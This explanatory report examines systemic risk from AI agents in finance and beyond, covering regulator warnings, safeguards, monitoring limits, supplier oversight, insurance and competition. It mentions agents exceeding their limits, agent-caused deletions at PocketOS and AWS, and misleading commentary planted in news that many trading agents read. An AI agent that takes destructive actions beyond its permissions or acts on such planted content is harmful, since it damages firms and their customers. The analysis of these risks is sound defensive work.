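The FSB's final guidance in October focused more than the draft did on agents that act unpredictably or exceed their limits. The draft had suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees", but the FSB dropped this idea and warned that agents don't reason like people, as PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that firms should define when an agent needs human approval.

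The IMF's October stability report concentrates on other dangers, which The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* lists as a sell-off in AI investments, rising government bond yields and a major cyberattack. Investors could lose confidence in AI companies and cause the sell-off even if no trader used an agent. But the borrowing that would make the sell-off worse would also magnify an agent's mistake. According to Realtid, hedge funds' share positions and borrowing against shares have grown from 10% to about 15% of advanced economies' GDP since 2024. The IMF still found banks' capital robust overall, although MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that banks with 22% of global banking assets came out weak in the IMF's stress test.

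Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in October that advances in AI had made the technology a "systemic risk". Cyprus Mail reports that her main concern was attackers who use AI to break into banks. She wants banks to prepare recovery systems that are entirely separate from their normal computers. In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had warned that similar models could lead firms to take correlated positions unintentionally.

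Breeden's separate systems could get a paralysed bank running again, but they wouldn't help if every bank's agents sold the same shares while the computers were working normally. A trading halt could interrupt that selling, but it couldn't restore a bank's payment records.

A manipulator could exploit agents that behave alike without breaking into any system. Cecchetti and colleagues describe malicious actors who use AI to persuade investors to take a position and then bet against it. Someone could use the misleading commentary in Ross and colleagues' simulation in the same way, by planting it in news that many agents read. Security software might not detect this, because each agent would be reading a public report and making an authorised trade.

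## What reduces the risk and what it costs

A bank can limit how much its trading agents sell without human review, even though it can't keep every misleading report from reaching them. Such a limit addresses only one step between delegated work and widespread failure. The table shows what each main measure makes less likely and who pays for it.

| Measure | What it makes less likely | Who mainly pays |
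|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions and reversible actions | An agent's mistake does serious damage | The deploying firm, and anyone who has to wait |
| Staged updates | A faulty update reaches every firm at once | Customers who get improvements late |
| Second provider and practised fallback | A provider's outage stops the firm's work | The deploying firm |
| Spare capacity | A failed provider's customers overload its rivals | Providers, and their customers through prices |
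| Public oversight | A supplier neglects risks to its customers | Suppliers and taxpayers |
| Insurance | A loss bankrupts a firm | Policyholders |
| Competition measures | Many firms depend on one provider | Large providers, and perhaps customers |

Most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from ordinary software and from accidents in which one was missing. Nobody appears to have compared similar firms that run agents with and without them.

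### Permissions and delays

Narrow permissions leave an agent without the means to do something harmful, so a firm doesn't have to foresee why it might do it. The freight broker could let its booking agent accept loads worth up to $5,000 on standard terms, and have separate software hold anything else for an employee. Software outside the model has to enforce the limit because the model can fail to follow a written instruction. Nagaraj and Lee suggest setting limits according to how many steps an agent takes between human checks, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how much it can reach. An agent that sends payments therefore needs tighter limits than one that drafts memos, even if both run on the same model.

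Tighter permissions would probably have prevented the deletions at PocketOS and AWS. But both companies had given more access than they realised, so a firm may believe it has this protection when it doesn't. An agent can also do harm through actions that are each permitted, for instance by booking 40 loads of $5,000 with the same fraudulent carrier. The broker would also need a daily cap.

The main drawback is that the checks interrupt employees. If 5% of the broker's 300 daily loads fall outside the limits and each takes an employee ten minutes, employees spend two and a half hours a day on checks. Employees who find this tiresome may approve loads without reading them, or widen the limits until few loads trigger a check.

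The broker can't forbid its agent to pay carriers, but it can delay each payment so that staff have time to cancel it. Suppose staff take 12 hours on average to notice a wrong payment, and are equally likely to notice it in each hour until they do. A 24-hour hold would then stop 86% of wrong payments, and a 48-hour hold 98%. At $1,500 a load, a one-day hold means that the broker always owes carriers an extra $450,000, and borrowing that amount at 10% interest would cost the carriers $45,000 a year.

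### What monitoring can't do

A firm might prefer to let its agents act freely and have people or other software watch them. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this can't protect against irreversible actions, such as a payment that nobody can recall. In their model, these actions happen at random at a rate Λ, so the chance of at least one in a period T is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

At a rate of 2% a year, the chance over ten years is 18%. Only taking away the agent's ability to perform the action changes that chance; adding monitors or making them faster doesn't. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators can't remove the system-wide part of this risk by watching agents, and should limit firms' shared dependence on any one foundation model before something goes wrong.

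This result depends heavily on the assumption that the irreversible action takes no time and that its rate depends only on what the agent is able to do, regardless of what the monitors do. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption.

The assumption fails when an action can still be reversed for some time after it starts, as with a payment on hold. Nagaraj and Lee accept this, but they class the delay as prevention because somebody has to build it in beforehand. They also accept that the result weakens if a reviewer can block the action. If review stopped 90% of irreversible actions, the rate in the example would fall to 0.2% a year and the ten-year chance to 2%.

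The assumption also leaves out early warnings. An agent may do something odd before it does something disastrous, and a firm that switches it off then prevents whatever it would have done later. The theorem is a good argument for putting a hard limit or a delay on every irreversible action, but it doesn't show that monitoring is useless against such actions.

Review that usually works can still let many failures through at a large scale. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined but couldn't examine everything, and about 660 irreversible failures got through in a million sessions. In Nagaraj and Lee's calculation, the cheapest acceptable mix of safeguards made 99% of the irreversible actions impossible, even though prevention was assumed to cost four times as much per unit as review. All these inputs are illustrative.

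Nagaraj and Lee find that monitoring is decisive for reversible mistakes, provided that staff can notice and react in time to contain the damage. The monitors also have to differ from one another. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the scores of five monitors reduces the variance of the error by 40%, and no number of monitors can reduce it by more than 50%. A firm that checks an agent with several copies of one model may get little more protection than it would from a single copy.

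### Updates in stages

A provider can release a new model to 1% of its customers, check for problems, and then extend the release. This limits a common shock if the fault appears immediately, as CrowdStrike's did, but not if it stays hidden for months, as Microsoft's did.

Trials of an update can easily miss agents' rare errors. If an update makes the booking agent misread one load in 1,000, a trial on 300 loads has only a 26% chance of including such a load. A trial on 3,000 has a 95% chance, but somebody still has to recognise the error. The broker can run its own trial by giving yesterday's bookings to both the old and new versions and comparing the results. It then pays for the work twice and depends on the provider to keep the old version available.

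Slow releases also conflict with security. According to the Reuters report *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, published by CNA, Denis Beau of the Bank of France has suggested that regulators could eventually set deadlines for installing security patches, because AI speeds up the discovery of weaknesses. A short deadline leaves less time for a trial. Providers could release urgent security fixes quickly and other changes slowly, but a security fix can change an agent's behaviour too, as Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 did.

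### Backups that work when needed

A second provider protects the broker against an outage only if the same event doesn't stop both. Two providers may rent machines in the same data centre, or depend on the same network or sign-in service. The broker can ask about this before signing a contract, but either provider may later move its model. Separately developed models also make many of the same mistakes, so a second provider protects better against outages than against wrong answers.

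Some companies avoid the risk of switching between clouds by running on several all the time. Form3, a payments company, says this design keeps its payments moving when one cloud provider has a disruption, though this is only the company's own account (The Paypers, *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*). Companies that do this have to pay for several working systems instead of one.

Spare capacity is expensive because the machines stand idle most of the time, but customers can reduce the amount they need by deciding beforehand which work is urgent. In the earlier four-provider example, the three survivors had room for 60 of the failed provider's 100 units of work. If only 50 of those 100 units are urgent and the rest wait, the survivors can take all the urgent work. But every customer has a reason to call its own work urgent, so providers would have to charge more for a reserved place.

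People can also do the work if they practise. Suppose the broker has its employees book 30 loads by telephone every week. At 15 loads per person per day, this takes two days of one person's work and costs about $600 a week, or $31,000 a year. In a full-day outage, eight practised employees can book 120 loads and save the broker $24,000 in margin. Practice also slows the loss of skills and can reveal problems, such as carriers' telephone numbers being stored only in the system that would be down in an outage.

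### Why firms protect themselves too little

If a full-day outage happens once every two years, the telephone practice saves the broker an average of $12,000 a year, less than half of what it costs. Suppose it also saves carriers and shippers $50,000 in each outage, or an average of $25,000 a year. The total benefit is then $37,000 a year, which makes the practice worth having, but the broker won't pay for it because most of the benefit goes to others. Economists call this effect an externality. The carriers and shippers could in theory pay the broker to keep practising, but there are hundreds of them and each would gain only a little.

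Contagion widens the gap between what preventing a failure is worth to a firm and what it is worth to everyone together. If each failure does the same damage, prevention is worth twice as much to everyone as to the firm when the branching ratio (the average number of further failures each failure directly causes) is 0.5, and ten times as much when it is 0.9. Nagaraj and Lee also find that firms underinvest in preventing cyberattacks, in proportion to how far a failure can spread. In Elliott and colleagues' model of supply networks, firms invest just enough to leave the network at the edge of collapse, for a similar reason.

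If every other broker's agents fail at the same time, a broker with a working backup can take their customers and raise its prices. This gives firms a private incentive to choose a less popular provider, which may offset part of the externality in competitive markets. The incentive is much weaker for hospitals, which don't profit when a nearby hospital closes.

Making the broker pay for the losses it causes would correct its incentives, but only up to the value of the company. A broker worth $500,000 can't pay $5 million in damages, so it has no reason to guard against the other $4.5 million. Courts also struggle when thousands of people each lose a little. These limits are the main argument for direct rules, which finance has used most extensively.

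### Oversight of suppliers to finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report incidents and control their dependence on suppliers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) points out that these rules cover AI systems that support financial services.

DORA also lets regulators oversee important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19 critical providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and IBM. According to HotNews.ro's *Furnizori „critici” de tehnologie*, supervisors examine whether these companies' governance and risk management will keep their services running.

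No company that specialises in AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on the list. On 2 December 2026, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, told Reuters that AI companies would probably meet the criteria in future and were interested in joining. CNA reports that he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI company to be on the list "sooner rather than later".

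Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle from 13 July 2026. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine. These companies must identify and manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). Regulators can demand information, assess a supplier's resilience and enforce the regime's rules.

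British financial firms must identify their important services, set the longest tolerable disruption to each, and show that they can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. If a bank decides that payments can stop for at most two hours but its fallback takes six, it has to improve the fallback.

None of this protects the freight broker or a hospital. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) notes that the British oversight covers only a supplier's systemic services to the financial sector. Other customers may still benefit when a cloud company improves a data centre they share with banks. But keeping a data centre running doesn't prevent a faulty model update, and the oversight may not cover the model's developer.

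The House of Commons Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as finance uses more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its headline figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority.

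It is too early to tell whether direct oversight works. Microsoft's 24-hour outage came a year after its EU designation and four months after its British one, which shows that designation doesn't guarantee reliability. But supervisors had had little time to find and correct weaknesses. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If the suppliers pay, they may pass some of the cost on to their customers.

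These rules deal better with a service that stops than with one that keeps running but makes bad decisions. Shelby gives the example of a lender that moves into a new group of customers. Its AI system scores every application on time, so no alarm goes off, but its decisions get steadily worse. A limit on the length of an outage doesn't cover this case. The lender would have to monitor the quality of the decisions and define in advance how bad they can get before it treats the service as failed.

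European securities regulators plan a joint review in 2027 of AI tools and chatbots used in investment services, including firms' safeguards against false or misleading results, according to Sözcü's *AB'de yapay zekâ devlerine doğrudan finansal denetim gündemde*.

A financial firm also remains responsible for suppliers it may not be able to check. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while a customer knows how it will use the model but may never hear about the weaknesses. They want regulation to divide responsibility according to what each company knows and controls, with the regulated firm still primarily responsible. Microsoft, which both supplies and uses AI, helped to fund the research. Dividing responsibility may lead each company to blame another, whereas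 customers know to complain to their bank when the bank is responsible.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act applies to every sector, so it reaches model providers that DORA doesn't. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to test their models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. The incident reports could be especially useful, because if an airline and a hospital report the same strange error in one week, an authority that sees both reports may recognise a shared cause that neither organisation could.

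The Act defines systemic risk by what the most advanced models can do, and presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hacker and colleagues argue that this definition leaves out much of what makes a risk systemic, including failures that arise when several models interact. They also argue that a smaller model built into critical infrastructure could do more damage than a larger one that few people use. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but they note that the criteria are still tied to the most advanced models.

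The Act also contains little about continuity. Shelby argues that a firm could use an accurate, fair and well-documented AI system and still have no way to work without it. The Act's duties make a provider more likely to find a dangerous flaw before release, but they don't require the provider to keep spare capacity or its customers to keep a fallback.

### Insurance and the common shock

An insurer can cover agents' mistakes cheaply if the mistakes are independent. Suppose 10,000 firms each buy a policy that pays $50,000 if their agent fails, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing in a year. The insurer expects 100 claims, or $5 million, so it needs to charge each firm $500, plus a little for expenses and years with more claims than expected.

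If all 10,000 firms use one model and have a 1% chance each year of failing together, the expected cost is still $5 million a year, but the insurer owes $500 million in a year when they fail. It has to hold that money or buy the protection from others. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting $500 million at risk, that adds $40 million a year, or $4,000 for each policy. The price of a policy rises from about $500 to $4,500, although no firm is more likely to fail. Spreading the risk among insurers that also cover storms and earthquakes would lower the price, but it would stay above $500.

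Insurers therefore use policy wording to limit what one event can cost them. An aggregation clause defines which claims count as a single event. Suppose an AI provider's bad update makes a software vendor's agent faulty, and 1,000 customers each claim $20,000 from the vendor. The vendor's policy pays up to $5 million for each event, after the vendor has paid the first $25,000 itself. If every claim is a separate event, the insurer pays nothing, because no claim reaches $25,000. If all the claims count as one event, the insurer pays the full $5 million, which could determine whether the vendor survives.

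Insurers have also begun to exclude AI. In 2025 the American insurer WR Berkley drafted an exclusion covering any use of AI for several kinds of liability policy, and standard exclusions for generative AI became available for American general liability policies in January 2026. But Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that don't mention AI. This "silent coverage" is risky for both sides because the insurer hasn't charged for the risk and the firm can't be sure that it is covered.

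Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they share data on incidents and agree on definitions and safety standards. They cite the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards. An insurer that charges less for agents with narrow permissions would give firms a reason to adopt a safeguard they might otherwise skip. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and several of his co-authors work for insurers or AI developers, so they have a financial interest in a larger market. Their proposal would work best for failures that a single firm can prevent.

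Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from the common shock, the failure of a model provider, for as long as those losses remain uninsurable. This protects the insurers but leaves the freight broker without cover in the one event that would also hit its competitors and trading partners. They estimate that private insurers could, with difficulty, absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars. Above that amount, they expect governments to carry most of the cost, with help from industry funds and from bonds whose investors lose money after a disaster.

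A government guarantee would keep insurance available after a disaster. When insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, construction projects stopped until the American government stepped in. But a guarantee moves the cost to taxpayers and gives firms less reason to avoid the most popular AI provider. Charging firms more for cover if they depend on a widely used model would reduce that problem, although many firms don't know which model their software uses.

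### Competition, portability and open models

Competition authorities can block mergers, forbid exclusive deals, or require a large cloud company to sell computing power to its rivals on equal terms. These measures could lower prices and keep any one provider from dictating conditions to its customers. They do less to prevent simultaneous failures. If equal access to one company's cloud allows five new developers to compete, customers have five more models to choose from, but all five run in the same data centres and could fail together.

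Portability rules make it easier for customers to leave a provider. The EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers switch providers since September 2025, and is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. A similar rule for AI agents could let the broker take its instructions, permissions and records of past work to a new provider in a standard format. If this halved the $30,000 switching cost in the earlier example, the broker would recover the cost in 7.5 months instead of 15. The broker would still have to test the new agent on its own bookings. If thousands of firms could move in an hour, a provider's failure would also send more work to its rivals at once.

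Splitting the market among more providers also raises total costs, because each has to train and test its own model. At $1 billion a model, ten providers would spend $9 billion more than one. Smaller providers may also have less money for safety testing and security, and close competition may tempt all of them to release models early.

Whether this makes fragmentation worse depends on how damage grows with the number of firms affected. Suppose a single large provider has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, while five smaller ones each have a 3% chance because they test less. Each firm is then three times as likely to lose its agents with five providers. If damage is proportional to the number of firms affected, the single provider is better. But if damage grows with the square of that number, losing all the agents is 25 times as bad as losing a fifth of them, and five independent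 providers cause about a third less damage on average. This advantage shrinks as the five have more in common.

The second assumption seems more realistic for time-critical work. If a fifth of brokers stop, the others can take most of their loads, but if all of them stop, nobody can. The risk of attack is another reason to avoid depending on one model. Nagaraj and Lee show that if an attack costs the same however many firms use the model, the most popular model is the most attractive target. However, a small provider with poor security may be easier to break into.

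Open-weight models offer protection that a second contract can't, because no provider or government can switch off a copy on the broker's own machine. The broker has to pay for the machine and for someone to run it. Twenty brokers could share one standby machine that can serve two of them at a time. That would be enough if one broker had a problem of its own, but if the provider they all normally use failed, the machine could serve only two of them at a time.

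Open weights also make some safety problems harder to correct. Anyone with a copy of the model can remove its safeguards. When a developer hosts a model, it can fix a dangerous flaw for every customer, but customers who run their own copies each have to install the fix, and some never will.
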